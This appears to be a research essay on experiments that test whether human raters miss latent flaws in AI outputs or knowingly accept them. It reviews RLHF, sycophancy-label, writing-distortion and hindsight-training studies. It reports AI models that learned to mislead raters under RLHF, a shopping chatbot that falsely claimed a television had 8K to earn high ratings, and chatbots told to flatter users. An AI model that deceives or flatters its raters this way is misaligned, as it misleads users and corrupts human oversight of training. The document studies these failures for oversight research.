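Kabir and colleagues observed that programmers sometimes underestimated how much was wrong with an answer. A rater might likewise see the copied rule and assume that fixing it takes five minutes. To recognise this kind of mistake, the experimenter needs a written estimate of what will go wrong, how likely it is, how long the repair will take, who will have to deal with it and when. For the payment function, the estimate would cover the refund that is too small, the hours spent tracing the error and the chance that the shop changes its discount in a given year. Writing the estimate before the ratings come in also stops the experimenter from adjusting the severity to suit the result.

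The experimenter can vary when the flaw will matter. Some raters could read in the request that the shop will revise its discount next month, and others that it will do so in two years, while the code stays the same. But any mention of a coming change could prompt raters to look for repeated rules. The raters who judge the repaired version should therefore see the same dates, and the experimenter should measure detection separately for each date.

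### Hits, misses and false alarms

Reporting the flaw in the flawed version is a *hit*, and failing to report it is a *miss*. Reporting the same flaw in the repaired version is a *false alarm*. Hits alone can mislead, because a rater who suspects duplication in every function will never miss a copied rule.

Suppose raters tick a box if they think the code repeats a rule. A share $h$ of those with the flawed version tick it, and so do a share $f$ of those with the repaired version. If raters who miss the flaw tick the box as often as raters who see the clean code, then

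$$h = d + (1-d)f \quad\text{and so}\quad d = \frac{h-f}{1-f}$$

where $d$ is the detection rate. With 40% hits and 20% false alarms, the detection rate is 25%. With 40% hits and no false alarms, it is 40%. Asking raters to point to the repeated lines is better than a tick box, since a lucky guess is much less likely.

Hosking and colleagues found that raters raise false alarms about specific errors when an answer is irrelevant. They paired some answers with requests the answers had not been written for, which made them irrelevant but no less true. Crowdworkers still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer and let it influence their judgement of each specific error. A rater who finds the payment function too long might tick "repeats a rule" just because of its length.

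Tone also affects how often raters miss errors. Hosking and colleagues compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful checks of a subset of the answers. The last column of the table below divides the crowdworkers' rate by the researchers' rate. This ratio is the largest share of wrong answers the crowdworkers could have caught, assuming all their marks were correct and the subset was typical.

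| How the model was told to write | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Largest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there, even though their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the answers, so their exact figures should be treated with caution, but the differences are large. Raters may well notice fewer flaws in a payment function when the coding agent calls it clean and ready to use than when it presents the same code without comment. The flawed and repaired versions therefore need the same accompanying text.

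### Asking before or after the rating

If the experimenter asks Ruth whether she saw the copied rule before she rates, the question sends her looking for problems. Hosking and colleagues had one group give only an overall score, and another check a list of errors before giving a score. For almost every type of error, the scores followed the error marks more closely when the same people had checked for errors first. Checking may have made the errors count for more, or people who disliked an answer may have marked more errors in it, as they did with the mismatched answers. Either way, a score given after a checklist can't replace an ordinary rating.

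Asking afterwards has a different problem, because the question itself can reveal the flaw. Once Ruth hears "Did you notice that the rule appears four times?", she can look back, see the copies and honestly believe that she had seen them all along. In the experiment in which Wu secretly swapped people's choices, nine participants objected to none of the swaps during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire at the end. Their answers don't show whether they had noticed and kept quiet, or whether the questionnaire made them realise what had happened.

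People's explanations of their choices don't help much either. One of Wu's participants chose an answer that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page presented the rejected answer as the participant's choice, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information", although it contained the false claim that Lucifer is a planet.

The experimenter can avoid some of these problems by asking different groups different questions. One group only rates the code. After their choices are final, the experimenter asks them an open question, such as "What would you change in this code?", and counts how many mention the copied rule without a hint. This count is probably too low, because some raters who noticed the rule won't bother to mention it. A second group from the same pool gets the same code and the same amount of time, but is told to find as many problems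 as possible. Their count is probably too high, because ordinary raters don't search that hard. If 15% of the raters mention the rule and 45% of the searchers find it, a detection rate of 25% from the formula in the previous section is plausible, but 70% is not.

### Raters who earned more for being right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* measured very directly how often raters miss flaws. Ten students with Python experience judged programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. A second group of 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged answers about long passages and had three minutes per answer.

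The paper reports how often raters approved wrong outputs, which it calls "false positives" and this report calls misses. For wrong programs, the miss rate rose from 29.6% before RLHF to 47.9% afterwards. For wrong answers about passages, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward model had learned from judgements on that same task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when the reward model was built from general chat preferences. After RLHF, raters spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

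Raters also had no financial reason to approve a program after finding a bug in it. They earned $9 for rejecting a wrong program with full confidence and $1 for approving one with full confidence.

However, some of the raters who approved wrong programs had doubts. Raters stated their confidence, in steps of 25%, that an output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. The additional approvals of wrong programs after RLHF came mostly at 75% confidence. These raters may have been uneasy without having found anything specific. Recording confidence lets an experimenter see such unease, which a choice alone would not show.

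Later work has cast doubt on what caused the increase. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the original code cut the passages so short during training that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward model was given no passage at all, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the passage experiments and switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had barely changed in the original experiment.

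They did not retrain the programming model, but they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. The code also limited the length of the programs, which may have pushed the model towards writing dense programs that are hard to check.

The criticism of the training is convincing, so the 24.1 and 18.3 points are not good estimates of what ordinary RLHF does. It matters less for whether people notice flaws. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings, and whatever made those programs hard to judge, experienced raters with money at stake still approved between 30% and 48% of the wrong ones. Those rates are for small models from 2023, though, and may not hold for the code that today's systems write.

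### Programmers who preferred wrong answers

Kabir and colleagues also asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow. ChatGPT's answers came from the free version at the time, which was based on GPT-3.5. Each participant had 20 minutes and got through about five questions, which left about four minutes per pair of answers. Participants could run code and consult documentation. They rated both answers for correctness and other qualities, without knowing which was which, and then said which they preferred.

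Participants failed to recognise wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. The 77% is less damning than it sounds, because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly. If participants had ignored correctness and seen all the questions equally often, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong.

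In follow-up interviews, Kabir and colleagues asked participants why they had preferred one answer to the other. They report no participant who, like Daniel, noticed an error and preferred the answer anyway. Ten of the 12 named correctness as a main reason for their preferences. Of those who had accepted a wrong answer, seven said that its thorough and logical explanation had convinced them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Two participants preferred an answer with an obvious error, but they resemble Ruth because they had also marked it as correct.

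This is only weak evidence that raters rarely discount flaws knowingly. There were few participants, the interviews lasted about ten minutes, and people may be reluctant to admit choosing an answer they knew was wrong. The participants had also just rated each answer for correctness, which probably made them weigh correctness more heavily than usual. Finally, the errors made the answers wrong immediately, and a programmer who would never accept code that doesn't work might willingly accept code that will be hard to change next year.

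The ratings could provide better evidence than the interviews because they don't depend on anyone's memory. If a participant gives an answer a low score for correctness and prefers it a minute later, they have knowingly discounted the flaw. A repeat of the study could count such cases, although asking about correctness would still influence the preferences that follow.

### Why a gap between accuracy and approval doesn't reveal its cause

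People often approve of less accurate outputs, but this may be because they miss the errors rather than because they don't care about accuracy. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals did. But different people gave the scores and marked the errors, so the scorers may have seen the errors and not minded, or may not have seen them at all.

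More recently, Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, created four versions of an assistant by varying the instructions to GPT-5.4-mini. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, one was mildly flattering, one was strongly flattering and one had no special instructions. In a test where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions, 44.7% for the mildly flattering one and 8.7% for the strongly flattering one.

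Two hundred people then each used one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. On a five-point scale, the accurate version averaged 3.66 for respectfulness and the strongly flattering one 4.47. Participants were also least satisfied with the accurate version. The strongly flattering assistant and the one without instructions got similar ratings, although their accuracy under pressure differed greatly.

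The participants may not have realised that a flattering assistant abandons correct answers so readily. Nobody had told them about the test, and an assistant has few chances to be plainly wrong when discussing plastic bags. If so, the ratings reflect a failure of observability. But participants might also have known and not cared, because they enjoyed being agreed with. Or they may have been reacting to the accurate version's tone, which the instructions changed along with its willingness to disagree. Naveed and Fain note that their result does not mean that people knowingly preferred wrong answers, and that they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks.

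A disclosure experiment could show whether raters are unaware of the flaw or indifferent to it. After people talk to the strongly flattering assistant, but before they rate it, the experimenter would tell a random half of them how rarely it ends up with the right answer when a user pushes back. To control for tone, the experimenter would also need a counterpart to the repaired version, an assistant that is just as warm and complimentary but keeps its correct answers when a user objects.

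## Testing with general warnings

AI products such as ChatGPT carry a notice that the AI can make mistakes. A researcher can run a disclosure experiment with a similar statement, a *general warning*, telling raters that AI outputs tend to have a certain flaw but not whether the output in front of them has it. General warnings take little work, because the same sentence can be used for thousands of outputs without anyone inspecting them. But they are a weaker test than pointing out the flaw in a specific output, because raters can believe the warning and still not know that the output in front of them is flawed.

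### What a general warning changes

Suppose Ruth would mark the payment function down by 3 euros if she knew it contained the copied rule. She hasn't seen the rule, but she thinks there is a 10% chance that a function like this repeats its rules, so she marks it down by 0.30 euros. Apart from this discount, she values the function at 2 euros more than its rival. A general warning raises her estimate of that chance to 40%, and a specific disclosure raises it to 100%.

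| | Ruth's estimate of the chance | Amount she marks the function down | Function's lead over its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10% | 0.30 euros | 1.70 euros |
| General warning | 40% | 1.20 euros | 0.80 euros |
| Specific disclosure | 100% | 3.00 euros | −1.00 euros |

Ruth would reject the function if she knew about the copies, but the general warning doesn't change her choice. A researcher who tried only the general warning might conclude that she knew about the flaw and accepted it.

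The table assumes that the warning doesn't apply to the rival, for instance because a person wrote the rival. In an ordinary RLHF comparison, an AI system wrote both functions, so Ruth would mark both down by 0.30 euros without the warning and by 1.20 euros with it. The lead would be 2 euros either way. A general warning may therefore have no effect on a comparison, even if every rater believes it and strongly dislikes the flaw.

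A warning may also make Ruth look for copies. If she finds them, she knows what a specific disclosure would have told her. If she finds none, she may relax too much. Suppose she accepts the 40% figure and thinks she would spot copies nine times out of ten. After a search that turns up nothing, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the function has copies she missed as

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.1}{0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.6} \approx 6\%$$

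This is lower than the 10% she started with, so the warning can make a rater who overestimates her ability to spot flaws trust a flawed function more.

If preference for the flawed version falls after a general warning, the warning may simply have made raters suspicious of everything. To check this, the experimenter should show some raters the same warning with the repaired version. If they lower their ratings as much as other raters do for the flawed version, the warning hasn't helped raters tell the two versions apart.

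### Writers who preferred distorted paragraphs

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used general warnings to test whether people knowingly accept a flaw. In their first study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with three political propositions, such as that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. For each proposition, they also listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words giving their opinion. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's own paragraph. Participants edited the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion and said which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

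Participants preferred the AI's paragraph in 63.0% of 4,503 cases and their own in 15.7%, and had no preference in the rest. Convenience is an unlikely reason, since they had already written their own. In about half of the cases where they preferred the AI's paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better.

A separate group of 10,017 readers, who weren't told that AI might be involved, rated the paragraphs. The AI's paragraphs, including the writers' edits, gave these readers a different impression of the same writers. Röttger and colleagues also asked the writers to rate their agreement that they were okay with AI causing each kind of change, from 0 (strongly disagree) through 50 (ambivalent) to 100 (strongly agree).

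| How the writer or the writing seemed with AI | Change in readers' ratings, out of 100 | Writers' average tolerance, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in political opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers also tended to dislike the idea of AI changing how readers saw their emotions or background, and the AI's text did both. For example, it made them seem less angry, better educated and richer.

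The added extremity is a latent flaw. The flaw is the impression strangers will form, which the writer can't see on the page, and any harm happens when somebody reads the paragraph.

Röttger and colleagues considered two explanations for why writers chose text with effects they objected to. One was ignorance, in which writers might not notice the distortions or might not know that AI text can have them. The other was an implicit trade-off, in which writers recognise the distortions and accept them for benefits such as clarity. This distinction is close to the one between Ruth and Daniel.

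In the second study, 669 new writers followed the same procedure, but most of them also saw a pop-up message, which they had to acknowledge before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between the two paragraphs. For 154 writers, the message described the two distortions that writers in the first study had liked least, which were seeming more extreme ("AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme") and seeming less open to changing one's mind. For 160 writers, it described the two most welcome effects, clearer and more relevant writing. Another 185 read about all four effects, and the remaining 170 saw no message.

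The writers who saw no message edited 23.1% of the AI's paragraphs and preferred the AI's paragraphs to their own 57.8% of the time. None of the three messages changed either figure to a statistically significant degree. Röttger and colleagues conclude that being unaware of possible distortions is unlikely to explain why writers prefer AI text.

### Why ignorance is still a possible explanation

That conclusion covers only half of what Röttger and colleagues had called ignorance. The messages warned writers that AI text can be distorted, but not that the paragraph on the screen was, so a writer could believe the warning and still not notice the distortion. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the finding when it describes writers as preferring AI text "even when made aware of" the distortions.

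Writers also had some reason to regard their own paragraph as an exception, because the distortions varied widely. In the first study, AI made writers who had sounded unsure seem 18.3 points more confident, but it added only 2.6 points for writers who had already sounded confident. The other ratings on a 100-point scale also changed more when the writer's own text had scored low. A warning about what AI "tends to" do applies to both groups, so writers can't use it to work out which group they are in.

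Rereading the paragraph may not have helped much, because writers know what they meant and may read an overstated sentence as merely clear. The AI's text may even have changed what they thought. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) cites growing experimental evidence that writing with AI can change the opinions people hold afterwards. In one study of more than 2,500 people, described in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, and some received suggestions from an AI that the researchers had steered towards one side. If a draft has shifted a writer's opinion to match it, the writer will see no need to correct it.

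Röttger and colleagues collected no reader ratings in the second study, so nobody can check which paragraphs were distorted. Warned writers might have turned down the most exaggerated paragraphs and kept the rest, which would suggest that the warning helped them notice the exaggeration.

The message about welcome effects had no reliable influence either. Perhaps writers could already see that the AI's paragraph was clearer, since they had their own to compare it with. Or perhaps, like many participants in the lightbulb experiment, they didn't take in what they had read.

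The groups were also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Suppose the 154 writers who read about the unwelcome distortions had preferred AI text as often as the control group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would be roughly ±6 percentage points if each writer's three choices were independent, and roughly ±11 points if each writer chose the same way every time. A fall of 10 points would be important, and Röttger and colleagues later caused a fall of about that size by making the AI's text itself less extreme.

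The 11-point fall in preference is evidence against the idea that most of these writers didn't know AI exaggerates and would have dropped its text on finding out, since preference would then have fallen much further. It is also plausible that writers made a trade-off, accepting 4.5 points of extra extremity in exchange for a paragraph that readers find 23.4 points more informative.

But a trade-off doesn't easily explain why writers left more than three-quarters of the paragraphs untouched, since they could have toned down an overstated sentence and kept the rest. Writers who noticed such a sentence and objected to it would probably have changed it, unless the objection was too weak to be worth the effort. If they couldn't tell which sentence was the problem, they would have left it alone even after a warning.

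### Warning labels on a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. Each of the 2,610 participants had an eight-turn conversation with a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict in their life, such as a time they had excluded someone. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

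One group saw an ordinary chat window. The others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation:

- The basic label said "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy label said that the chatbot was AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The impact label repeated the sycophancy warning and added that such behaviour has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

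The basic label had no detectable effect on any measure. The table shows the effects of the other two labels compared with no label, in standard deviations of the participants' answers. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
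| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

The effects in the first four rows are statistically significant but small. An effect of 0.18 means that if we picked at random one participant who saw the label and one who saw none, the first would trust the chatbot less than the second about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

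Ibrahim and colleagues infer that labels change what people think of the chatbot without reducing its influence on them. The evidence that labels don't reduce its influence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Before running the experiment, they decided to call a label ineffective only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. Neither label in the table meets that standard for people's belief that they were in the right, since the intervals include improvements of 0.19 and 0.20. The estimates, −0.08 and −0.09, are also close to the −0.11 for objectivity, which counted as a real change. The evidence is stronger for repairing the conflict, where the impact label clearly did little, though the sycophancy label's interval still reaches 0.17.

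All the participants talked to the flattering chatbot. Earlier experiments had compared such a chatbot with one that didn't flatter and found that flattery made people less willing to repair a conflict. This experiment didn't include that comparison, so we can't tell how much influence there was for the labels to remove.

### Influence that survives a warning

Suppose the influence did survive intact. That would mean something different from a preference that survives. A writer who learns that AI text exaggerates and still picks it may have decided that it is worth having anyway. But a woman who reads the sycophancy label and comes away surer that she was right to exclude a friend hasn't decided to accept a false belief in return for a pleasant conversation. She may want to correct for the flattery and not know how. The label doesn't say how much of the chatbot's support was unearned, or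 whether she was wrong at all. (Some participants presumably were in the right, and they had no reason to change their minds.)

So lasting influence is not evidence that people knowingly discounted the cost. The labels changed the measures in this experiment that most resemble a rating. Both explicit labels made people less likely to want to use the chatbot again, and the impact label lowered their opinion of its answers by 0.14 standard deviations. Participants seem to have cared about sycophancy once they heard of it, although a banner that criticises a chatbot may also prompt people to mark it down.

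The same split could occur when people rate code. Suppose the AI system describes its payment function as clean and easy to maintain, and Ruth reads a label with the warning that such descriptions are often too generous. She might trust the system less and rate it lower for honesty, but still think the code is clean because she doesn't know about the copied rule.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations for their result. Flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and the labels didn't weaken those feelings. People may also accept that a chatbot misleads users in general but doubt that it misleads them personally. The second explanation would fit Röttger and colleagues' writers equally well, since the pop-ups in that study were just as general.

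### When the warning tells people nothing new

A warning can inform only people who don't already know its content. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people, representative of the US population. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. When respondents marked phrases in sample notices as helpful or unhelpful, they liked reminders to check the results but not reminders that AI can be wrong.

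Suppose an experiment uses the warning "AI can make mistakes", and it puts off 20% of the people who learn something from it. If 70% of participants already knew, preference across the whole group would fall by only 6 percentage points. A study as small as Röttger and colleagues' second one could easily miss that change, even though preference would have fallen by 20 points among the people the warning informed.

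This doesn't settle what happened with the political paragraphs. Kelley and colleagues asked about factual errors, made-up information, claims that experts would reject, typos and ignored instructions. Someone can know about all of these without suspecting that AI makes their politics sound more extreme.

People who know that AI makes mistakes also don't necessarily find them. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI results at least sometimes. These answers are self-reported, and 11% of the 890 mentioned checking when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit fails when errors are hard to detect. A latent flaw gives such people no reason to start checking, and a general warning adds little to the suspicion they already have.

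An older experiment shows more precisely when disclosure changes a decision. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave 545 people transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth in each. They then saw an AI's guesses and could keep their own or switch. They earned a $3 bonus if their final guess on one randomly chosen transcript was right.

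The guesses came from GPT-4, a leading model at the time. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right about one, two or three of the five, depending on the group. Half of the participants learned this accuracy rate before making their final choices, and the rest were not told.

When the AI was right only 20% of the time and participants didn't know it, they relied on it so much that their final guesses were worse than their first ones. Telling them the rate prevented this. When the AI was right 60% of the time, participants relied on it about equally whether or not they knew the rate, and their accuracy improved in both cases. Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how many of the AI's guesses they thought were correct. Participants had expected too much of the weaker AIs, while the best one roughly met their expectations.

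Their model of the decision explains the pattern. Let $p_i$ be a person's own chance of guessing correctly, $p_e$ the chance they expect the AI to have, and $p_a$ the AI's real chance. The person switches to the AI's guess if $p_e > p_i$ without disclosure, or if $p_a > p_i$ with it. Disclosure therefore changes the decision only when $p_i$ lies between $p_e$ and $p_a$.

Suppose someone is right 40% of the time, expects the AI to be right 55% of the time, and so switches to the AI's guess. They would still switch after learning that the AI's real accuracy is 60%, or that it is 45% and they had overrated it by 10 points. Only a figure below 40% would make them keep their own guess. Unchanged behaviour can therefore mean that people's beliefs were already right, or that they were wrong by too little to change their choice.

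The 20% figure was also a general warning, because it didn't identify which guesses were wrong. It could work because it gave a specific and very high error rate, 80%. The warning "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme" gives no rate, and the average change it refers to was modest. The participants in the game-show experiment also stood to lose money if they ignored what they had learned.

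The transcripts GPT-4 got wrong were also hard for people. Participants who had the 20% advisor did worse than chance on their own, so differences between the advisors partly reflect how hard the transcripts were. Comparing informed with uninformed participants avoids this problem, because both groups read the same transcripts. But people's expectations of AI have probably changed since 2024, so an accuracy rate that surprised them then may not surprise them now.

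Researchers who use a general warning should therefore measure what raters believe with and without it. Röttger and colleagues could have asked writers, after their final choice, how extreme a stranger would find the AI's paragraph, and compared the answers with readers' ratings. If unwarned writers guessed accurately, they already knew what they were choosing, and a warning could hardly have changed their minds. If warned writers still guessed too low, they had not learned from the pop-up how extreme the paragraph would seem to readers.

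## Naming the specific flaw and showing its consequences

A specific disclosure identifies a flaw in the output being rated, so raters don't have to guess whether a general warning applies to it. The experimenter can either just name the flaw or also show the damage it does. This choice affects how to interpret a change in the raters' preferences.

### Four messages about the payment function

An experimenter could give raters any of the four messages below. Each one also includes everything in the rows above it.

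| Message | Sample wording | What the rater learns |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "This function has a flaw that its tests do not reveal." | This output is flawed |
| Location | "The discount rule appears in four places: new orders, invoices, renewals and refunds." | What the flaw is, and where to check it |
| Cost | "There is a 30% chance that the shop changes the discount within two years. If it does, there is a one in three chance that a developer misses a copy. Tracing and fixing the error would then take about ten hours." | How much harm to expect, and when |
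| Demonstration | "The shop has cut the discount to 5%. A developer has updated three of the four copies. A customer who paid 190 euros returns the order. Refund: 180 euros." | What the failure looks like when it happens |

If Ruth hears only that a flaw exists, she has to guess what it is. She might imagine that the function leaks card numbers and reject it for a flaw it doesn't have. The experimenter would then learn nothing about how much she minds the copied rule.

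Once she knows where the copies are, she can look at them herself. Daniel already knows where they are and accepts them because he thinks the shop rarely changes its prices. He would learn nothing new from the location, but he might from the cost estimate. If he had put the chance of a price change at 2% when it was 30%, he knew about the flaw but underestimated its cost. An experimenter who disclosed only the location would wrongly treat his choice as fully informed.

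None of the messages describes the code as "badly structured". Such a verdict would influence how much raters mind the flaw, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. Raters can also rely too heavily on verdicts. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, with ten forms of help from an AI fact-checker. The study focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence. The fact-checker judged 60.5% of these correctly, compared with 71.3% for the majority verdict of unaided people.

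People relied too much on the fact-checker when the display included its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped them when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong, though the benefit disappeared as people gained practice. For the payment function, the equivalent is to highlight the four passages and let raters judge them.

### Why a demonstration is different in kind

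The first three messages describe the function at the time of rating, when the failure is only a possibility. The demonstration shows the rater a later time, when the failure has happened.

In the example, the chance of a failure is 30% × 1/3, or 10%, and a failure means ten lost hours, so the expected loss is one hour. Suppose the function's plain layout saves its maintainers two hours of reading. Someone who knows all this and weighs it correctly should choose the function. If the same person then watches the refund fail, the ten-hour loss is certain, and the function looks like a bad choice.

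That person's preference can change even though they knew about the flaw and made no mistake. A drop in preference after a demonstration therefore doesn't prove that raters had missed the flaw. It also doesn't prove that the later preference is right, since nine times out of ten the failure doesn't happen.

### Telling some raters and showing others

Using separate groups of raters solves this. One group gets no disclosure, another gets the flaw's location and the cost estimate, and a third gets the same text followed by the demonstration. The two possible results below are the share of raters who prefer the payment function to its rival.

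| | Told nothing | Told | Told and shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 70% | 42% | 40% |
| Result B | 70% | 67% | 40% |

Without the middle group, the two results would look identical, each showing a fall of 30 points. In result A, the text alone accounts for 28 of those points, so most of the raters who switched had lacked information. In result B, the text accounts for only 3. Raters knew about the flaw and its expected consequences and still chose the function until they saw the refund fail.

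Result B suggests that raters gave the cost little weight because it was distant or uncertain, or failed to imagine it. Someone can read "ten hours" without picturing a day and a half spent searching for ten missing euros. But raters may also have doubted the text until they saw proof, or treated the failure as certain after watching it.

A few additions help to separate these explanations:

- Before they choose, the told raters predict what the customer in the example will get back. Someone who answers "180 euros" has understood the failure, and someone who answers "190" has not.
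- They also state how likely they think the failure is. An answer far below 10% means that they did not believe or did not absorb the estimate.
- Some of the shown raters see ten possible futures, and the refund fails in only one. If these raters reject the function as often as those who see only the failure, the false impression of certainty probably isn't the reason.
- The date of the discount change varies among the told raters. If a later date makes them more willing to accept the function, they are discounting the cost for its delay.

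The experimenter should also apply the same discount change to the rival function and show raters the result. Otherwise raters compare one function's worst-case behavior with the other's ordinary behavior.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how ratings change once people learn how a decision turned out. Two hundred people shopped in a simulated online store with the help of a chatbot. Each had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and saw three products whose features were hidden. They could ask the chatbot about the required feature and the price before buying something or leaving.

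Buyers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, then learned whether the product met their requirement and rated their satisfaction again. Finally, they chose whether to keep the product or return it.

Half of the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained with Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), which uses ratings given after a simulated outcome.

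| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |
| Usefulness of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |

In the last row, a purchase scores −1 if the product lacked the required feature, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable product scores up to 1, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable product. The second chatbot did much better on this measure, but immediate satisfaction was almost the same for both.

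Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the rater has to predict. Someone who rates a chatbot immediately must guess whether the purchase will turn out well, and that guess depends on what the chatbot said. A chatbot can therefore earn a high rating by raising false hopes. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest 8K television. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 set and claimed it had 8K, although the product information didn't specify a resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 set that did have 8K. A simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so false claims no longer raise its rating.

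In training, another AI model simulated the human feedback by playing both the customer and the judge. Liang and colleagues compared its judgements with those of people in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each, and its choice of store matched the majority's every time.

The disappointed shoppers had almost certainly missed the flaw, since few people would knowingly buy a product without the one feature they needed, but this is an inference from the task. The same people rated before and after the outcome, and no group learned that a claim was false without also learning how the purchase had turned out. The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 therefore can't be divided between the effect of learning that the claim was false and that of seeing the outcome.

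The outcome was also much closer to a disclosure than to a consequence participants experienced. They learned one fact about an imaginary television purchase, just as raters learn one fact when they read where the copied rule is. The study is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss a hidden flaw, but weak evidence about costs that people know of and discount.

Liang and colleagues also prove that as a rater sees more steps into the future, her choices approach those she would make if she could see all of it. They assume that raters tend to choose the better of two outcomes, with more mistakes when the outcomes are close, and that each further step counts for less by a constant factor. The largest possible effect of the unseen steps shrinks by that same factor with every additional step she sees.

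The guarantee is weak when people discount the future only slightly. At a discount rate of 5% a year, showing the rater ten more years of outcomes shrinks the largest possible error by only about 40%. A rater who sees only the payment function's first year of use learns nothing about a refund that fails in the second. The theorem also assumes that the rater weighs the outcomes correctly, apart from random mistakes. If Daniel saw the refund fail and didn't mind, we couldn't use the theorem to determine whether he was giving the failure too little weight.

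Hindsight about one option can also leave another flaw hidden. The paper reports that a chatbot trained with hindsight told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only suitable one, although a $770 model also qualified. The customer saw only how the chosen dishwasher turned out, which didn't reveal the better deal.

### Written critiques

Writing specific disclosures by hand is slow, and researchers have trained AI systems to do it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that commented on code written by ChatGPT. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code, described each one, and ranked critiques of the altered code. Training rewarded the model for writing the kind of critique contractors ranked highly.

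One of CriticGPT's comments concerned a function that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The code only checked whether a file's path began with that name. CriticGPT quoted the faulty line, explained that a similarly named folder could pass the check, and suggested a safer method. A rater who reads this comment knows where the flaw is and how it could cause harm, but not how likely the harm is or how severe it would be.

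OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that people with access to CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people without it. Another contractor preferred the assisted critiques more than 60% of the time. However, assisted people reported more trivial or imaginary bugs than unassisted people, but fewer than CriticGPT alone.

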